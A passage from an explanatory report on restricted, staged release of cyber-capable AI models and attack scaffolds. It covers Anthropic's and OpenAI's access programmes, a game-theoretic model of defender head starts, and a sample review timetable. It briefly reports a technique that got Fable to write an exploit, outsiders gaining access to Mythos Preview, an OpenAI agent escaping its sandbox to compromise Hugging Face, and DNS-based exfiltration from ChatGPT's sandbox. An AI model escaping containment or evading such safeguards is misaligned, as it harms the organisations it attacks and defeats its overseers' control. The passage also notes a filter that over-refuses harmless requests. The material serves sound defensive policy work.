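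Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the defenders using Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

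Anthropic then tested the same technique on weaker models. Several could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. By this account, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, but partners abroad were still waiting.

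Anthropic tested weaker models only after the suspension. If the people judging the report had first asked what existing tools could do, they would have had a much better idea of whether an emergency order was necessary. A builder can prepare for the same question by including the best free agent's results in the review package.

Nine weeks of early access clearly helped Mozilla, but it's harder to judge how much the programme reduced attacks. That would require comparing attacks on partners' software after June with attacks on similar software whose makers had no early access. SC Media's *Why Anthropic was right to form Project Glasswing*, by an employee of a security company, supports the restricted release but argues that a head start is unlikely to soften a later full release, because programmers keep introducing new flaws. That is a good reason to keep improving defences after early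 access ends, but the earlier repairs still help, since an attacker with Fable can't use any of the 271 flaws against an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI chose to admit many more participants than Anthropic. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic's programme included roughly 40 organisations at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

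OpenAI's ordinary models refuse fewer security requests from users who prove their identity. Users who provide more evidence that they are defenders can apply for higher tiers. In April, the highest tiers offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and to analyse programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that clear criteria and automatic checks are fairer than choosing partners by hand.

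Identity checks are a weaker filter than personal selection, because a criminal may have genuine identity documents or use someone else's. OpenAI therefore also monitors how people use the model, and may restrict customers who don't want their data kept. This is a problem for defenders with good reason to want their data deleted, such as a hospital whose session logs may describe the weaknesses in its network.

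In June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). These companies could reach the small utilities that Glasswing missed, since a utility without security staff can still hire a company to test its network.

OpenAI became more selective with stronger models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August the company gave GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders, days after delaying its Astra model because of the hacking abilities Astra had shown in tests. In November it offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers at first. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) attributes this limit to fear of misuse. Anthropic had moved from a small group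 to general release with safeguards. Both companies now offer a restricted model to everyone and a less restricted one to approved defenders.

A scaffold's builder can copy the tiers on a small scale. Anyone who proves control of a network, for instance by placing a file with an agreed name on its server, could use the scaffold to scan that network from the builder's machine. This proof checks whether the user has a right to test the target, which is much easier than checking whether the user is honest. Only a few known testers would get the parts that carry out attacks.

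### How long a head start should last

Landolt and colleagues use a game to estimate how long defenders should have a new AI model to themselves. An AI company moves first, either releasing the model to everyone, releasing it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or keeping it from both. A defender and an attacker then race over one or more software flaws, and whoever lacks the new model uses the previous one.

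Each round lasts a week. Each player can attempt one step per round, with a fixed chance of success that depends on the player's model. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is released. Once the attacker has a working exploit, it can strike every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch.

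With a chance p of success each week, a step takes 1/p weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues put the attacker's chances with Mythos Preview at 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit, so an exploit takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same sum for the other cases gives these averages for a single flaw, if the attacker doesn't use the patch:

| Who gets Mythos | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender releases a patch after |
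|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Defender first | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing Mythos to everyone makes both the attacker and the defender faster, but it doubles the attacker's lead from one and a half weeks to three. The defender gets ahead only if it gets access first.

The company also loses something each week it holds the model back. Landolt and colleagues set this loss at 0.05 units, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw. With two flaws, the best head start was then 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it improved the defender's result by 3.48 units, while the delay lost the company 1.2 units. The attack frequency fell by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27.

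The direction of this result is more reliable than the number of days. The chances of success came from GPT-5.1, which played five "experts", including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimated weekly rates from test scores and other published evidence. When the researchers varied those estimates, some head start was still best in 95 per cent of trials for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. But the typical best window in those trials was 12 weeks, half as long, and they used only one flaw, while real software makers deal with hundreds.

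The best window length also depends on the cost of delay, with a higher cost giving a shorter window. Nobody has measured this cost, and the researchers chose a value from the range where an intermediate window is best. In the game, the defender can also see exactly how far the attacker has got. The game leaves out safeguards like Fable's, which let Anthropic release a version after nine weeks while still restricting its use for hacking.

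### Shorter windows for scaffolds

The attacker in this game can't get a substitute before the head start ends. That simplification is reasonable for a model that only a few companies could train, but not for a scaffold that a few programmers can rebuild in weeks. Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, so a 168-day head start might end just before substitutes appeared.

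Suppose capable attackers would need four weeks on average to build a substitute for the code, with the same chance of finishing each week. About 82 per cent would have one after six weeks and nearly all after 24. By then, giving selected defenders a head start would no longer be a reason to withhold the code, though keeping it from unskilled attackers might still be.

A shorter window also limits what defenders can do. In a few weeks, they can change weak passwords, close exposed services and write detection rules. That is usually too little time for a vendor to patch a flaw and all its customers to install the patch. In the game, installation alone takes nine weeks after the patch is released. The builder should choose early users who can act quickly and judge the window by how many repairs they finish.

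Publicly announcing the design shortens defenders' head start further, because others can start copying it that day, as they did with AlphaEvolve. A builder who wants to give defenders a head start should tell them about the design privately and publish it when the head start ends.

### How private review goes wrong

Access can leak through people the builder never chose. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview soon after its release, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. They used information that hackers had taken from another company to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks, but it still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic could eventually cut off such access because the model ran on computers it could control. If a reviewer leaks a scaffold's code, the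 builder can't get it back. Running the scaffold on a private server and asking each organisation to name everyone with access, including contractors, both help. If reviewers must have the code, giving each a slightly different copy makes a leak easier to trace.

A review can also become a formality if the builder has already fixed the release date and promised the code to a conference, because reviewers can then comment but can't change anything. The opposite problem arises when a reviewer can block release indefinitely without giving a reason. The builder can avoid both problems by agreeing in advance to answer each objection in writing and to delay release only for a stated repair with an end date.

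Early users may also want the early-access period to continue. A security company with exclusive use of a good tool can sell tests that its competitors can't offer, and it may sincerely believe that the public isn't ready for the tool. The builder should publish the criteria for access, reserve some places for small organisations and ask early users to declare what they gain. A fixed end date matters more than any of these, because then nobody has to persuade the early users to give up their advantage.

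Testing an agent can cause harm, as when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository* (2026), Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to isolate test agents from other networks, define their targets and record every action. Organisations also need to secure the internal services that an agent can reach, such as a store of software packages.

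Blocking web access may not be enough to isolate a scaffold during testing. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how the security company Check Point got data out of ChatGPT's isolated coding environment using DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into network addresses. Check Point reported this privately and OpenAI fixed it. A builder who can't close off channels like this should have a better-equipped reviewer run the dangerous tests.

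### A timetable with an end

The timetable below sets out who receives the scaffold for private review, the deadline for their response, and what happens if they don't reply. It lasts six weeks, which suits a scaffold that others could rebuild in one or two months. A builder who expects others to rebuild it sooner should shorten the timetable.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −14 | The builder writes to possible reviewers without technical details. Those who accept name a person to handle the review and declare their interests. |
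| 0 | The builder sends the package, states the decision date and publishes a hash of the scaffold without describing it. Early users start work. |
| 3 | Reviewers have confirmed receipt. The builder replaces any who haven't. |
| 14 | Reviewers report whether they could repeat the main results, and raise any serious objections. |
| 35 | Reviewers deliver a written verdict. Anyone who wants a delay names the repair, who will make it and when it will be ready. |
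| 42 | The builder publishes the account of the review and decides what to do with each part of the scaffold. |

The builder can extend the deadline once, by up to 14 days, for a repair that someone has identified and started. If a reviewer doesn't respond, the deadline stays the same, and the builder doesn't treat the silence as approval. If the code leaks, an equally good tool appears, or attacks begin, the builder tells everyone involved and decides within two days what to do.

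Each flaw that the scaffold finds has its own disclosure deadline, which may fall later. The builder leaves these flaws out of the account and removes any prompt or module that would lead a user straight to one of them.

Suppose the builder of a penetration-testing scaffold asks a security firm and a national cyber agency to review it, and gives four hospital groups early access. The agency agrees but never confirms receipt, so on day 3 the builder replaces it with a university team. The security firm repeats the builder's tests and measures an uplift of 26 points, while the builder had measured 30. On day 20 a hospital finds that the scaffold can reach patient records through a flaw in a commercial program, and the builder reports the flaw to the vendor. On day 35 the vendor asks for ten more days to finish the patch.

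The vendor has named a repair and a date, so the builder moves the decision from day 42 to day 52. On day 52 the builder publishes the account, including both measurements and the agency's silence. The hospitals have fixed most of what the scaffold found, but thousands of other hospitals haven't tested anything, and the harm from open release still outweighs the benefit. So the builder keeps the attack modules on a private server, opens applications to other hospitals under published criteria, and sets a date three months later to measure the uplift again. If the vendor had not finished the repair by day 52, the builder would still have published the account on time but left out the flaw.
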